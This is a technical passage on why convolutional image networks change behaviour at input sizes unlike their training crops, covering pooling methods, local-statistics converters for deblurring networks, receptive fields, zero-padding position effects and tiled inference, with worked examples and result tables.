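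Lowe and colleagues tested log-average-exp at image sizes the networks had not been trained on, using two ten-category subsets of ImageNet, one with easily distinguished categories and one with ten breeds of dog. They resized the test images, cropped them, or surrounded them with zeros or random noise. For networks trained at 256 pixels, log-average-exp kept accuracy high over a wider range of sizes than the mean did on both subsets. A learned mixture of mean and maximum did even better on the easy categories and less well on the dogs. For networks trained at 128 pixels, the three methods performed about equally on the easy categories. On the dogs, log-average-exp with $t = 1$ was worse than the mean at the training size and better when the size differed by about a third.

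Of these tests, the padded images come closest to a wider view, because the subject stays the same size in pixels while the feature map grows. But the border is all zeros, with no parked cars or other objects, so the test measures how much blank surroundings dilute the average and provides little evidence about false responses in a busy scene.

The power mean is another compromise. For a channel with values $x_i$ that are zero or positive, it is

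$$\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}.$$

Generalized-mean pooling with an exponent of $p = 1$ gives the ordinary mean, and the result approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. *Fine-tuning CNN Image Retrieval with No Human Annotation* (2017) proposed this pooling for finding photographs of a particular object or place, a task where systems often use large images.

Suppose a channel has the value 10 in 12 cells and zero elsewhere. When the map grows from 49 to 196 cells, the ordinary mean falls by 75%, from 2.45 to 0.61. With $p = 3$ it falls by only 37%, from 6.26 to 3.94. Raising the exponent to about 6 for the larger map would restore the value to 6.26, so an engineer could in principle compensate for a known increase in map size by changing one number after training.

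In *MultiGrain*, Berman, Jégou and colleagues (2019) tried such a change on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 224-pixel crops, some with the ordinary mean and some with $p = 3$, and tested them on larger images. They chose the test exponent by making five altered copies of each of 2,000 training images and finding which exponent best matched the copies with one another. The best exponent was 4 for images with a longer side of 500 pixels and 5 for 800 pixels. The table gives the percentage of correct top guesses.

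| Test size | Trained with the mean | Trained with $p = 3$, exponent unchanged | Trained with $p = 3$, exponent raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 77.0 | 77.4 | – |
| 500 | 76.5 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| 800 | 73.5 | 76.2 | 77.2 |

Raising the exponent added 0.6 points at 500 pixels and 1.0 at 800. Training with $p = 3$ contributed more. But the larger tests changed both the size of objects and how much of the photograph the network received. At 224 pixels it received only the central square, and at 500 and 800 it received the whole photograph, enlarged. For a photograph with sides in the ratio 4:3, the 500-pixel test magnifies objects about 1.5 times and adds the 43% of the picture that the central square leaves out. The number of cells rises from 49 to 192. The gain therefore can't be credited to better handling of a wider view alone. The decline at 800 pixels, where objects are about 2.3 times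 as large as in the 224-pixel test, is expected from the previous section. Berman and colleagues also attribute it to the difference in scale.

He and colleagues' spatial pyramid pooling keeps some information about where things are. It divides the feature map into a fixed number of bins, for example a 3 × 3 grid, a 2 × 2 grid and one bin for the whole map, and takes the maximum of each channel in each bin. With 256 channels, these 14 bins produce 3,584 numbers for an image of any size, so a fully connected layer can follow.

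The bins grow in proportion to the image. When the image is magnified, each bin still covers the same part of the scene. When the image shows a wider view, each bin covers more of the scene, and an object that used to fill the top left bin may end up in the middle one. The fully connected layer has separate weights for each bin, so it processes the object with weights fitted to a different place. Each bin also has more cells in which a false response can occur. He and colleagues improved accuracy by also training on shrunken regions, but this prepares a network for magnification, not for a wider view.

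### Averages inside the network

A restoration network outputs an image, so it has no final average over the whole map. It often has averages between its convolutions instead. One common source is the squeeze-and-excitation block, which strengthens some channels and weakens others according to the overall content of the image. The block first computes the mean $z_c$ of each channel $c$ over all $HW$ positions. A small fully connected network $g$ converts these means into one multiplier per channel, and the block applies each multiplier everywhere:

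$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} x_c(i,j), \qquad s = g(z), \qquad y_c(i,j) = s_c\, x_c(i,j).$$

As in a classifier with global average pooling, a larger image causes no size mismatch. The deblurring network MPRNet uses these blocks. HINet, another deblurring network, uses instance normalization, which computes a mean and a variance for each channel:

$$y(i,j) = \frac{x(i,j) - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} x(i,j)^2 - \mu^2.$$

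In another invented example, the motion of a passing cyclist blurs part of a 720 × 1280 pixel frame. The blurred part is a square the size of one of MPRNet's training crops, or 7% of the area. A channel that responds to blur has a mean of 0.8 inside the square and 0.1 in the rest of the frame, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each part. The squeeze-and-excitation block computes its multipliers from a mean of 0.8 if the network receives only the square, but from a mean of 0.15 if it receives the whole frame. With the whole frame, the block therefore treats the cyclist as if there were almost no blur.

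Instance normalization can reverse the sign of a value. At a position inside the square where the channel has the value 0.6, the layer computes (0.6 − 0.8)/0.2 = −1 in the crop. In the whole frame, the standard deviation is about 0.27, and the result is (0.6 − 0.15)/0.27, or about +1.7. If the next function replaces negative values with zero, the network discards this value in the crop but keeps it in the frame.

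The frame mean is close to the average of the crop means over all crop positions, so it is not an unusual value for the network. But individual crop means vary around that average. During training, the multipliers therefore vary with each crop and can suit a sharp wall or a blurred cyclist, whereas on a whole frame the same set applies to both.

Chu and colleagues measured the effect in MPRNet on GoPro, a standard dataset of blurred street scenes paired with sharp versions. They recorded the channel means at one of the network's squeeze-and-excitation blocks and found that the distribution for training crops differed clearly from the one for whole test frames.

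### Replacing whole-frame averages with local ones

Their remedy, the test-time local converter, changes only the region over which the network averages. In training, the means cover the whole crop. After training, the converter gives every position its own mean, taken over a window of $K_h \times K_w$ positions around it:

$$\bar{x}(i,j) = \frac{1}{K_h K_w} \sum_{(p,q)\, \in\, \text{window around } (i,j)} x(p,q).$$

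A converted squeeze-and-excitation block then computes separate multipliers for each position. A converted instance normalization layer uses a local mean and a local variance, and it computes the variance by also averaging the squared values over the same windows. The weights do not change, so the network needs no retraining.

With a window of 384 × 384, a direct calculation would add up 147,456 values for every position. A table of running totals, or prefix sums, avoids this. Let $S(i,j)$ be the sum of all values in rows 1 to $i$ and columns 1 to $j$. The sum over a window from row $t$ to row $b$ and from column $l$ to column $r$ is then

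$$S(b,r) - S(t-1,\,r) - S(b,\,l-1) + S(t-1,\,l-1).$$

The two subtractions remove the part above the window and the part to its left. Both parts contain the upper left corner, which is therefore subtracted twice, so the last term adds it back once. After the program fills the table in a single pass over the map, a window of any size needs only these four entries.

Graphics processors compute running totals inefficiently because each total depends on the one before it. In MPRNet, a straightforward version of the converter increased the time per frame from 1.60 to 2.03 seconds. Computing the means from a coarser sample of positions reduced this to 1.69 seconds without lowering the measured quality.

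The gains are in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the restored image with the sharp original. For a largest possible pixel value $M$ and a mean squared error $\mathrm{MSE}$, it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

so an increase of 0.65 dB on one image means a squared error about 14% lower. The table shows the results for three deblurring networks on GoPro and on HIDE, a second collection of blurred photographs.

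| Network | GoPro, original | GoPro, converted | Gain | Gain on HIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINet | 32.71 | 33.08 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| MPRNet | 32.66 | 33.31 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Restormer | 32.92 | 33.57 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

Before conversion, the three networks were only 0.26 dB apart on GoPro, so the correction improved results by more than the difference between architectures. It also moved MPRNet from last place to ahead of HINet.

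Chu and colleagues found the same thing for individual layers when they trained versions of a simpler network that differed only in the kind of global operation. On whole frames, the version with instance normalization scored 30.95 dB and the one with squeeze-and-excitation scored 30.82 dB. After conversion, they scored 31.11 dB and 31.21 dB. A developer who compared only the unconverted versions on whole frames would have chosen instance normalization, which does worse once the averages match their training range.

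Another comparison supports the explanation that the size of the averaging region causes the loss. When Chu and colleagues cut the frames into overlapping pieces of 256 × 256 pixels, the size of the training crops, the unconverted MPRNet improved from 32.66 to 33.15 dB, three quarters of the gain from the converter. However, this method took 6.50 seconds per frame and left visible lines where pieces met.

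In the classifier experiments of Touvron and colleagues, restoring the training distribution of the pooled values recovered almost nothing at large sizes. The two results are compatible. Magnification changes the features themselves, so correcting their average leaves most of the problem in place. With a wider view, the local features change little except through the global operations. A local mean also restores information about each region that the frame mean had lost.

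### Choosing the window, and what it cannot correct

MPRNet performed best with a window of 384 pixels, somewhat larger than its training crop, though every tested window from 256 to 640 pixels improved on the original network. Chu and colleagues suspect that a larger window supplies more information but moves the statistics further from those in training. To set the window for every layer, they pass a calibration image of the chosen size through the network once and record the size of each feature map. If a layer's map is a quarter as wide as the image, its window is a quarter of the chosen width.

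A window centred near the edge of a frame would extend past it, so the converter copies the statistics of the nearest complete window. With a 384-pixel window in a 720 × 1280 frame, complete windows fit around only about a third of the positions. The other two thirds, including the whole top and bottom of the picture, use copied values. For a pedestrian at the lower edge, the converter therefore computes multipliers from a region that is the right size but not centred on the pedestrian.

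The gains vary with the task. Chu and colleagues report 0.48 dB for deblurring video, 0.42 dB for removing haze from outdoor scenes and 0.18 dB for removing rain. For removing noise the gain was at most 0.15 dB, perhaps because neighbouring pixels contain most of what a network needs to estimate noise. These figures are all averages over test sets, so individual frames may still have got worse.

Restormer needs a different version of the converter. Instead of taking a simple average, its global operation computes how strongly each channel relates to every other channel across the whole feature map. Repeating this for every position would take too much memory, so the converter applies the operation to a limited number of overlapping windows and averages the results where they overlap. This is closer to cutting up the feature map than to sliding a window across it.

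A classifier that uses local means must still combine them into one answer. On the 14 × 14 map of the traffic light example, a 7 × 7 window fits in 64 places. Averaging the 64 window scores would dilute the traffic light again, by an amount that depends on where it is. Taking the highest window score gives at least +0.94, as on the small map, and a single false cell raises a window's score to no more than −1.76. The remaining risk is that misleading background fills a whole window, and a wider view contains more windows where this can happen.

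### Restoration networks in 2025 and 2026

The converter is still in use. *Dual-Branch Remote Sensing Infrared Image Super-Resolution* (Ge, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that sharpens thermal images taken from the air. It averages the outputs of two networks and applies the converter to one of them, a transformer called HAT-L. On 12 test images, HAT-L scored 37.866 dB, the other network 37.827 and their average 37.870. There is no result for HAT-L without the converter, so these figures don't show the converter's effect.

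Ge and colleagues justify applying it to only one network by saying that the mismatch is most pronounced in transformers that compute attention within small windows. But attention within a fixed-size window is a local operation, which image size doesn't change. If HAT-L has mismatched statistics, another part of the network must cause the mismatch, so an engineer would do better to check each layer for global operations than to go by the type of architecture.

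Other developers avoid the large input altogether. One entry in *The Third Challenge on Image Denoising at NTIRE 2026* (2026) processes each photograph in pieces of 96 × 96 pixels that overlap by 60, then blends them with weights that fade towards the edges. Each piece starts 36 pixels after the last, so the network processes a typical pixel about seven times. The entry also restores eight rotated and mirrored copies of the image, which raises the total to roughly 57 times per pixel. That much computation may be acceptable in a competition, but probably not in a vehicle that has to process every camera frame in a fraction of a second.

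Small pieces also lack information about the rest of the picture. A network restoring an old film in separate pieces may give the same wall two slightly different textures. *HaineiFRDM* (2025) describes a system that first shrinks the whole frame to the size of one piece, restores it and enlarges the result. The system then restores the pieces at full resolution, using the enlarged frame as a guide to overall content and colour. It also passes stored information from earlier pieces to later ones so that neighbouring textures match.

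The first stage keeps the input size fixed by shrinking everything in the scene. If the frame is five times as wide as a piece, a scratch four pixels wide shrinks to less than one pixel, and the network may not detect it. The system therefore depends on the second stage for fine defects and uses the shrunken frame only for features that remain visible, such as the colour of the wall.

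## Receptive fields, zero padding and the training crop

A network with no global operations can still give different results on a larger image, because zero padding affects every output whose receptive field extends past the edge of the image. If the receptive field is wide compared with the training crop, that can be every output in the crop, but in a large image it may be only the outputs near the border.

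### Calculating the receptive field

Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, give a formula for the width $r_l$ of the receptive field after layer $l$. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i, \qquad r_0 = 1,$$

where $k_l$ is the kernel width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. This is the rule of Long and colleagues applied layer by layer. The product is the distance, in input pixels, between neighbouring values in the map that layer $l$ receives. A 3 × 3 kernel reaches one value further on each side, so it widens the receptive field by twice this distance. Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021), in *Size Matters*, print $k_l - 2$ in the same formula. That must be a slip, because a first layer with a 3 × 3 kernel would then have a receptive field two pixels wide.

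The table works through the first layers of VGG16, a simple classifier that alternates 3 × 3 convolutions with 2 × 2 pooling.

| Layer | Kernel width | Stride | Input pixels between neighbouring values it receives | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
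| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Convolution 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 32 |
| Convolution 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 4 | 44 |
| Convolution 8 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 60 |

Continuing this calculation gives a receptive field 196 pixels wide at the thirteenth and last convolution, slightly less than the usual 224-pixel training crop. ResNets downsample earlier, so their receptive fields grow faster. According to *Size Matters*, the receptive field is over 400 pixels wide in ResNet-18 and over 800 in ResNet-34, although both usually train on 224-pixel crops.

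### The effective receptive field

The pixels in a receptive field do not all matter equally. Five 3 × 3 convolutions in a row have a receptive field 11 pixels wide. Along one axis, the numbers of routes from these 11 pixels to the output are

$$1,\; 5,\; 15,\; 30,\; 45,\; 51,\; 45,\; 30,\; 15,\; 5,\; 1.$$

The middle five pixels have 201 of the 243 routes, or 83%. In two dimensions, the central 5 × 5 square has 68% of the routes on 21% of the area, while a corner pixel has one of the 59,049 routes. If all the weights were equal, each pixel's influence would be proportional to its number of routes. Trained weights differ, so an engineer has to measure the influence, for example by calculating how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly.

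Luo, Li, Urtasun and Zemel introduced the term *effective receptive field* in 2016 for the smaller part of the receptive field that measurably influences the output, but other papers define it differently. In *µSplit*, Ashesh, Krull and colleagues (2022) use it for the part of the receptive field that lies inside the input patch, however little its outer pixels influence the output. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) use it for a limit set by the architecture, which is the ordinary receptive field. The claim that the effective receptive field grows with the patch is therefore true by definition in *µSplit*, but an empirical claim under Luo and colleagues' definition.

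### When the receptive field is wider than the training crop

If the training crops are very small, the nine weights of a 3 × 3 kernel may never all act on real values at once. When VGG16 trains on 32-pixel images, its last three convolutions run on 2 × 2 maps, where the kernel always covers four real values and five padding zeros. A 64-pixel image produces a 4 × 4 map, and at the four central positions the kernel covers nine real values. Training never adjusted the weights for this case, so it doesn't ensure that the resulting sums are useful.

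The change is milder when the training crops are larger. With 224-pixel crops, the same convolutions run on 14 × 14 maps, where the kernel covers nine real values at 144 of the 196 positions (73%). At 448 pixels, it does so at 676 of 784 (86%). No individual layer receives an arrangement of padding and real values that it didn't receive in training.

The network's overall computation can still differ from training, because zeros added at an early layer affect the later ones. In a network with a receptive field 500 pixels wide, the receptive field of an output at the centre of a 64-pixel patch extends 218 pixels beyond the patch on each side. The patch fills 1.6% of the receptive field's area. Adding 24 pixels of real surroundings on each side roughly triples this to 5%, and a large enough image fills it. How much the output changes should depend on the effective receptive field. If the newly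 filled part has almost no influence, the network may behave nearly as before.

### Enlarged patches in microscopy

Ashesh and colleagues encountered this problem with networks that separate overlapping structures in microscope images. Biologists can mark two parts of a cell with the same fluorescent dye and photograph them together. The network has to split the combined image into two, one for each structure. One network they tested, a hierarchical variational autoencoder, compresses the image at several levels and then rebuilds it, with a random draw at each level. It was trained on patches 64 pixels wide, but its receptive field was about 500 pixels wide.

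The microscope images were much larger, up to 2,720 × 2,720 pixels, so the network had to process them in patches. Overlapping the patches gives each prediction more context, and this can be done in two ways. *Outer padding* enlarges the patch beyond its training size and keeps the predictions for the centre. *Inner padding* leaves the patch at its training size and keeps the predictions for a smaller centre. Both discard the predictions in a border called the halo. "Padding" here means real image content instead of zeros. The table gives the results for separating actin, a protein that forms filaments in the cell, from cell nuclei.

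| Method | Patch given to the network | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 64 × 64 | 31.4 dB |
| Outer padding | larger than 64 × 64 | 30.2 dB |
| Inner padding | 64 × 64 | 31.8 dB |

Adding real context by enlarging the patch made the predictions worse. On a single image, a loss of 1.2 dB would raise the squared error by about 32%. Outer padding reduced the square-shaped marks at the edges of the pieces, but brightness from the nuclei leaked into the actin image. Across three actin, nucleus and tubulin tasks and a fourth with mitochondria, inner padding improved results and then levelled off as the halo grew, while large amounts of outer padding made them worse. A related network without the random draws behaved the same way, so randomness does not explain the loss.

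Ashesh and colleagues attribute the loss to nonzero values filling a receptive field that contained mostly zeros in training. The measurements fit this explanation but don't rule out others, because the padding comparison covers only networks with very large receptive fields. A network of similar depth with a receptive field narrower than 64 pixels would be a useful control. If the explanation is right, outer padding should not harm that network.

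Inner padding with a halo of 24 pixels keeps only the central 16 × 16 pixels of each 64 × 64 patch, so the network has to process 16 times as many patches. It still receives only 64 pixels of context. To show the effect of limited context, Ashesh and colleagues made artificial images of wavy lines, in which the combination of two frequencies at opposite ends of a line determined where it belonged. An ordinary network with 64-pixel patches scored 28.3 dB on images 128 pixels wide and 19.4 dB on images 256 pixels wide.

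Their remedy is to give the network the patch's surroundings at lower resolution. Along with the 64-pixel patch, the network receives regions 128, 256 and more pixels wide, each shrunk to 64 × 64. Real content then replaces the zeros that would otherwise pad the deeper layers, in both training and use. On the actin and nucleus task, the best version scored 33.9 dB, compared with 33.4 dB for the ordinary network trained on 512-pixel patches. It matched or beat that network on three of the four tasks and needed much less memory. Inner padding added only 0.02 dB on average to the new design, compared with 0.33 dB for the ordinary network, as expected if the shrunken surroundings already provide most of the missing context.

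### Layers that contribute nothing on small images

A receptive field wider than the image can also waste layers. Richter and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten categories, and then attached a *probe* to each layer. A probe is a simple classifier that uses only that layer's output, so its accuracy indicates how much of the task the network has solved by that point. Probe accuracy rose until about the eighth convolution and then stayed flat.

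The receptive field formula predicts this point. Richter and colleagues define the *border layer* as the first layer whose input has a receptive field wider than the image. In the table above, this is the eighth convolution, because its input has a receptive field of 44 pixels, while the input to the seventh has one of 32, the width of the image. From the border layer on, a layer has no new part of the image to combine. The prediction held for four VGG networks of different depths and for a second dataset with images of the same size.

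The rule is less strict in other architectures. In networks with several parallel paths, layers stopped being useful once the smallest receptive field, rather than the largest, exceeded the image. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, let a ResNet keep improving past the border layer. Squeeze-and-excitation blocks give every position a summary of the whole map, but they did not change where the improvement stopped.

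The size of the object seems to matter more than the size of the input. In *Size Matters*, Richter and colleagues placed the 32-pixel images on a black canvas of 160 × 160 pixels, and the late layers contributed as little as they had without the canvas. When they enlarged the images to 160 × 160 pixels instead, more of the layers contributed.

Enlarging images can improve accuracy even when it adds no detail. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images at their original size was 84.64% accurate. Accuracy rose to 92.79% when the network was trained on the same images enlarged to 224 pixels, but was only 86.77% at 1,024 pixels. Changing the network can also reduce the mismatch. A version of ResNet-18 with a receptive field of 109 pixels reached 91.95% at the original image size. That version also downsamples less, which gives it finer feature maps, so the receptive field alone can't explain the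 gain.

Each of these networks ran at the size it was trained on, so the accuracies do not measure the effect of changing the input size, but they do suggest how a change could cause problems. If training on small crops leaves the last layers with nothing to combine, those layers may learn to do little more than pass on an answer that earlier layers have already computed. On a wider view, the last layers receive different content at different positions, which they have not been trained to combine. Neither paper by Richter and colleagues tests this case.

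### Zero padding as a position signal

Zero padding also makes a convolution's output depend on where in the image a pattern lies. Suppose a long row of ones, with a zero added at each end, is convolved with a kernel of three ones. The output starts 2, 3, 3, 3. Repeating the step gives 5, 8, 9, 9, and a third layer gives 13, 22, 26, 27. Each layer carries the effect of the border one position further in, so values near the edge depend on their distance from it, even though the input was the same everywhere.

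Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether trained classifiers contain information about position. They kept the weights of VGG16 and ResNet-152 fixed and trained a small readout, a single convolution without padding, to turn the networks' feature maps into a picture that gradually brightened from left to right. The target was the same for every photograph, so the content of the photographs could not help.

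The rank correlation between output and target, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation, was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. A readout attached directly to the photographs got 0.01. With the classifiers' features, the readout also reproduced the target when the input was plain black or white. In VGG16, the correlation rose with depth, from 0.10 for the first group of layers to 0.66 for the fifth, as expected if the effect of the border spreads inward.

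When Islam and colleagues removed the zero padding from VGG16, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. This supports the idea that padding is a source of the signal, but the weights had been trained with padding, so removing it also disturbed the other features. On segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, a VGG16 trained without padding scored 12.3 out of 100, compared with 23.1 for one trained with padding.

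But removing padding also shrinks the feature maps, which harms segmentation for a reason unrelated to position. In their later paper, Islam and colleagues separated the two effects in VGG11, using small images pasted onto a black canvas. The padded network scored 64.1 and the unpadded one 9.2. Stretching the unpadded maps back to full size raised the score to 61.9, so most of the loss in that test came from the shrunken maps. The comparison from 2020 may therefore overstate how much segmentation depends on a position signal.

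### Doubts about the measurements

Islam and colleagues also ranked padding methods in their later paper. In a five-layer network, the readout's correlation was 0.41 with zeros and 0.30 with circular padding, which continues the image with pixels from the opposite side. The correlation was about 0.21 with mirrored or repeated edge pixels and 0.20 with no padding. They concluded that zeros give the strongest position signal.

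Lin, Lee and colleagues dispute the reliability of such rankings in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022). They trained five networks for each padding method and applied the same kind of readout, with a bright blob in the centre as the target. For VGG19, the average correlation was 0.14 with zeros and 0.10 with circular padding. The standard deviation across the five networks was about 0.14 in both cases, and repeating the readout on a single network gave a similar spread. An untrained VGG19 with zero padding even scored higher than a trained one.

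This criticism seriously weakens the ranking, since a difference of 0.1 between padding methods could be chance. It does less to weaken the contrast between 0.93 for ResNet-152's features and 0.01 for the raw photographs, because that difference is much larger than the spread. The readout shows only that a trained extra layer can extract position from the features, not that the classifier's own output depends on it.

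Lin and colleagues also found a flaw in Kayhan and van Gemert's popular test of whether padding makes a network sensitive to position. In the test, a network decides whether a red square is to the left or right of a green one. During training, one answer always goes with squares in the upper half of the image and the other with squares in the lower half, and the test then swaps the halves. The flaw is that the background is black, so zero padding simply continues it. A network with a wider form of zero padding scored 89% on the swapped images, which made it appear to ignore position, but its score fell to 5% when the background was grey.

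Their own method measures the effect of the border more directly. They cut crops from 480 large satellite images and computed each crop's features twice, once with the usual padding and once with the real surroundings in its place. They then averaged the size of the change and divided it by the variation of the features across the map:

$$\frac{\mu\!\left(\mathrm{E}_n\!\left[\,\lVert F_n^{\text{real}} - F_n^{\text{padded}} \rVert_1\right]\right)}{\sigma\!\left(F_n^{\text{padded}}\right)}.$$

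Here $\mathrm{E}_n$ is the average over images, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over positions. Training increased this ratio from 0.07 to 1.23 for VGG19 with zero padding, and from 0.09 to 0.82 for ResNet-50. After training, the other padding methods gave similar values, between 1.15 and 1.25 for VGG19. One of these methods was designed to prevent any fixed pattern by filling the border with random values that resemble their surroundings. Most of the increase came early in training, and the change was usually largest in the corners.

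Lin and colleagues conclude that networks develop a position pattern during training whatever padding they use. However, the formula for their ratio averages the size of the changes, so changes that vary from image to image do not cancel out. Part of the ratio may therefore reflect ordinary use of context rather than a fixed code for position. Lin and colleagues caution against using the ratio to compare architectures.

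This ambiguity matters less for input size shifts, because using a whole image also replaces the crop's padding with real surroundings. The measurement shows that this replacement changes features near the former border, that trained networks are much more sensitive to it than untrained ones, and that the effect persists with other padding methods. It doesn't show how often the final answer changes.

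### When the border moves away

Zero padding cannot affect a feature whose receptive field lies entirely inside the image, so the architecture determines which positions in a larger image the padding cannot reach. At the last convolution of VGG16, the receptive field extends about 98 pixels to each side. In a 224-pixel crop, only the central 28 × 28 pixels, or 2% of the area, are further than that from every edge. In a 720 × 1280 frame, the share is 62%.

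Near the edges, the signal still depends on the distance from the edge in pixels. A point 50 pixels below the top edge is almost a quarter of the way down a 224-pixel crop, but only 7% of the way down the frame. If later layers use the signal to identify the upper part of the scene, the same signal now corresponds to a different relative height, and it is missing in the middle of the frame.

We can mostly only infer how much this affects the final output. Islam, Jia and Bruce resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels for both training and testing, so the border stayed in the same place for their readouts. In some of their sample photographs, cropping shifted the region that a network marked as most eye-catching, although the remaining content was the same. This is direct evidence that framing can change an output, but it comes from only a few examples.

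In the later paper, Islam and colleagues ran the most extensive experiment on distance from the border. They placed a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image in one cell of a larger canvas and trained a ResNet-18 to classify the image. The canvases ranged from 3 × 3 to 13 × 13 cells (96 to 416 pixels on a side). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all cells.

| Canvas and padding | 3 × 3 cells | 7 × 7 cells | 13 × 13 cells |
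|---|---|---|---|
| Black, zero padding | 82.9 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Black, no padding | 82.7 | 82.2 | 78.8 |
| White, zero padding | 82.4 | 81.7 | 79.7 |
| White, no padding | 82.1 | 66.4 | 24.9 |

Without padding, accuracy collapsed on a large white canvas but hardly changed on a black one. Islam and colleagues explain that a black canvas surrounds the image with zeros, much as padding does. The loss was not confined to the edges of the canvas. But they trained a separate network for each canvas size, so the experiment shows how padding affects learning on large inputs, not what happens when a network trained on small crops is run on a large image. As they acknowledge, stretching the unpadded maps also shifts features slightly out of line with one another, and this may account for part of the loss.

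The paper's comparison of receptive fields has a similar difficulty. On a 5 × 5 black canvas, a network limited to a receptive field of 33 pixels classified the images about as well as a ResNet-50, but scored 30.4 at marking their location, compared with 70.1 for the ResNet-50. The paper links this gap to the fact that the restricted network cannot use the border. A simpler possible reason is that the network has to label the whole 32-pixel square, and at a corner its receptive field includes only about a quarter of the subject.

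How training images are cropped probably matters too. If crops come from random places in a frame, their borders have no fixed relation to the scene, so distance from the border is a poor clue to where the sky or the road is. It is a much better clue if the training images are whole photographs shrunk to the input size. A network trained on random crops may therefore depend less on the position signal, though none of these experiments compares the two kinds of training.

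### Image sizes that make padding uneven

Strided layers can apply their padding on some sides only. As Alsallakh and colleagues derive, a layer uses its padding evenly if the kernel's last stop ends exactly at the edge of the padded map. With $h_{i-1}$ rows going into layer $i$, $h_i$ rows coming out and $p_i$ zeros of padding on each side, the condition is

$$h_{i-1} = s_i (h_i - 1) + k_i - 2p_i.$$

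The same condition applies to the columns. For a 3 × 3 kernel with a stride of 2 and one zero on each side, it becomes $h_{i-1} = 2h_i - 1$, the odd-number rule for ResNets. An input of 225 pixels meets this condition at all five downsampling layers, because the sizes run 225, 113, 57, 29, 15, 8. The standard input of 224 pixels fails it at all five, where the sizes run 224, 112, 56, 28, 14, 7. At those layers, the kernels reach the zeros at the top and left but never those at the bottom and right.

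This one-sided padding affects the weights. In ResNets trained at 224 pixels, the average kernels near the downsampling layers were visibly lopsided. Training at 225 pixels, with one constant row and column added to the same images, removed most of the asymmetry. The accuracy gains were small, and the paper doesn't report the variation between runs, but accuracy rose in all five classifiers tested, by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

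VGG networks have the opposite requirement because they downsample by 2 × 2 pooling without padding. VGG16 needs an input height and width that are multiples of 32, so 224 pixels works, but at 225 the first pooling layer drops a row and a column. No single input-size rule works for every architecture.

A ResNet trained at 224 pixels and run at 257 uses zero padding on all four sides in its downsampling layers instead of two. This may be one reason Touvron and colleagues found a sharp drop in accuracy just after 256 pixels, but neither their paper nor the one by Alsallakh and colleagues tests the connection. Alsallakh and colleagues point out that earlier studies of position information used image sizes that cause uneven padding, so part of the position signal in those studies may come from that unevenness.

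To avoid uneven padding, they recommend resizing the image to a suitable size or surrounding it with a neutral colour, both in training and in use. For a ResNet, the next suitable size above a 720 × 1280 frame is 737 × 1281. Changing the size only in use could make the network perform worse, because its existing weights were trained with zeros on two sides.

### Blind spots in a detector

Border effects can reach a network's final output, as Alsallakh and colleagues found in a traffic light detector. For small objects, the detector computes scores for "traffic light" and "background" on a grid of 45 × 80 positions. With an all-zero image, the background score was higher in a band near the top of the grid. They then made test images with a single traffic light, each time in a different place, and recorded the detection score. The detector missed the light exactly when the light was in that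 band.

Padding with mirrored pixels removed the band even without retraining, and retraining with it improved average precision, which counts both missed objects and false alarms. When a detection had to overlap the true box by at least 50%, average precision rose from 49.6% to 57.0%. When the required overlap was 75%, it rose from 3.7% to 8.4%, so the original padding had also made the boxes less accurate. Detection remained difficult at the right and bottom edges because the input size still caused uneven padding.

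These experiments kept the detector's input size fixed, so a change in input size did not cause the blind spot. The blind spot does depend on framing, because the band lies at a certain distance from the image border. Cropping out sky could move a traffic light into the band, and adding sky could move it out. If most traffic lights in a test set lie below the band, the average score would be good and would barely reflect the fault. Placing the same object at every position, at the input size the system will use, is a more direct check.

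Padding with mirrored pixels solves only part of the problem. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that networks trained this way still depend heavily on what lies beyond the border. Mirroring is also slower than zero padding, which according to Alsallakh and colleagues can make training and inference up to 50% faster than other methods. And mirroring does not help when the receptive field is much wider than the training crop, because it fills the area outside the crop with copies of the crop, while a larger image has new content there.

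## How tiled inference works and when it is exact

Some images don't fit into a graphics processor's memory even after training. A slide scanner in a pathology laboratory can produce images of ten billion pixels, and shrinking them would remove detail that the diagnosis depends on. The usual solution is tiled inference, in which a program cuts the image into tiles, runs the network on each one and joins the outputs. It suits dense prediction tasks, such as segmentation and restoration, in which the network outputs a value for every pixel. The joined output is identical to that of a single pass over the whole image for some networks, but for others no way of cutting the image achieves this.

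### Cutting, predicting and joining

*U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) described tiling for a network that segments microscope images. The network shrinks its feature maps with four 2 × 2 pooling layers, then enlarges them in four steps. Skip connections copy the larger maps from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, which helps the network locate outlines precisely. The original version has no zero padding, so every 3 × 3 convolution trims the edge of its map, and an input 572 pixels wide gives an output 388 pixels wide. The input tiles therefore have to overlap for the outputs to meet. At the border of the image, the program mirrors the image to supply the missing input.

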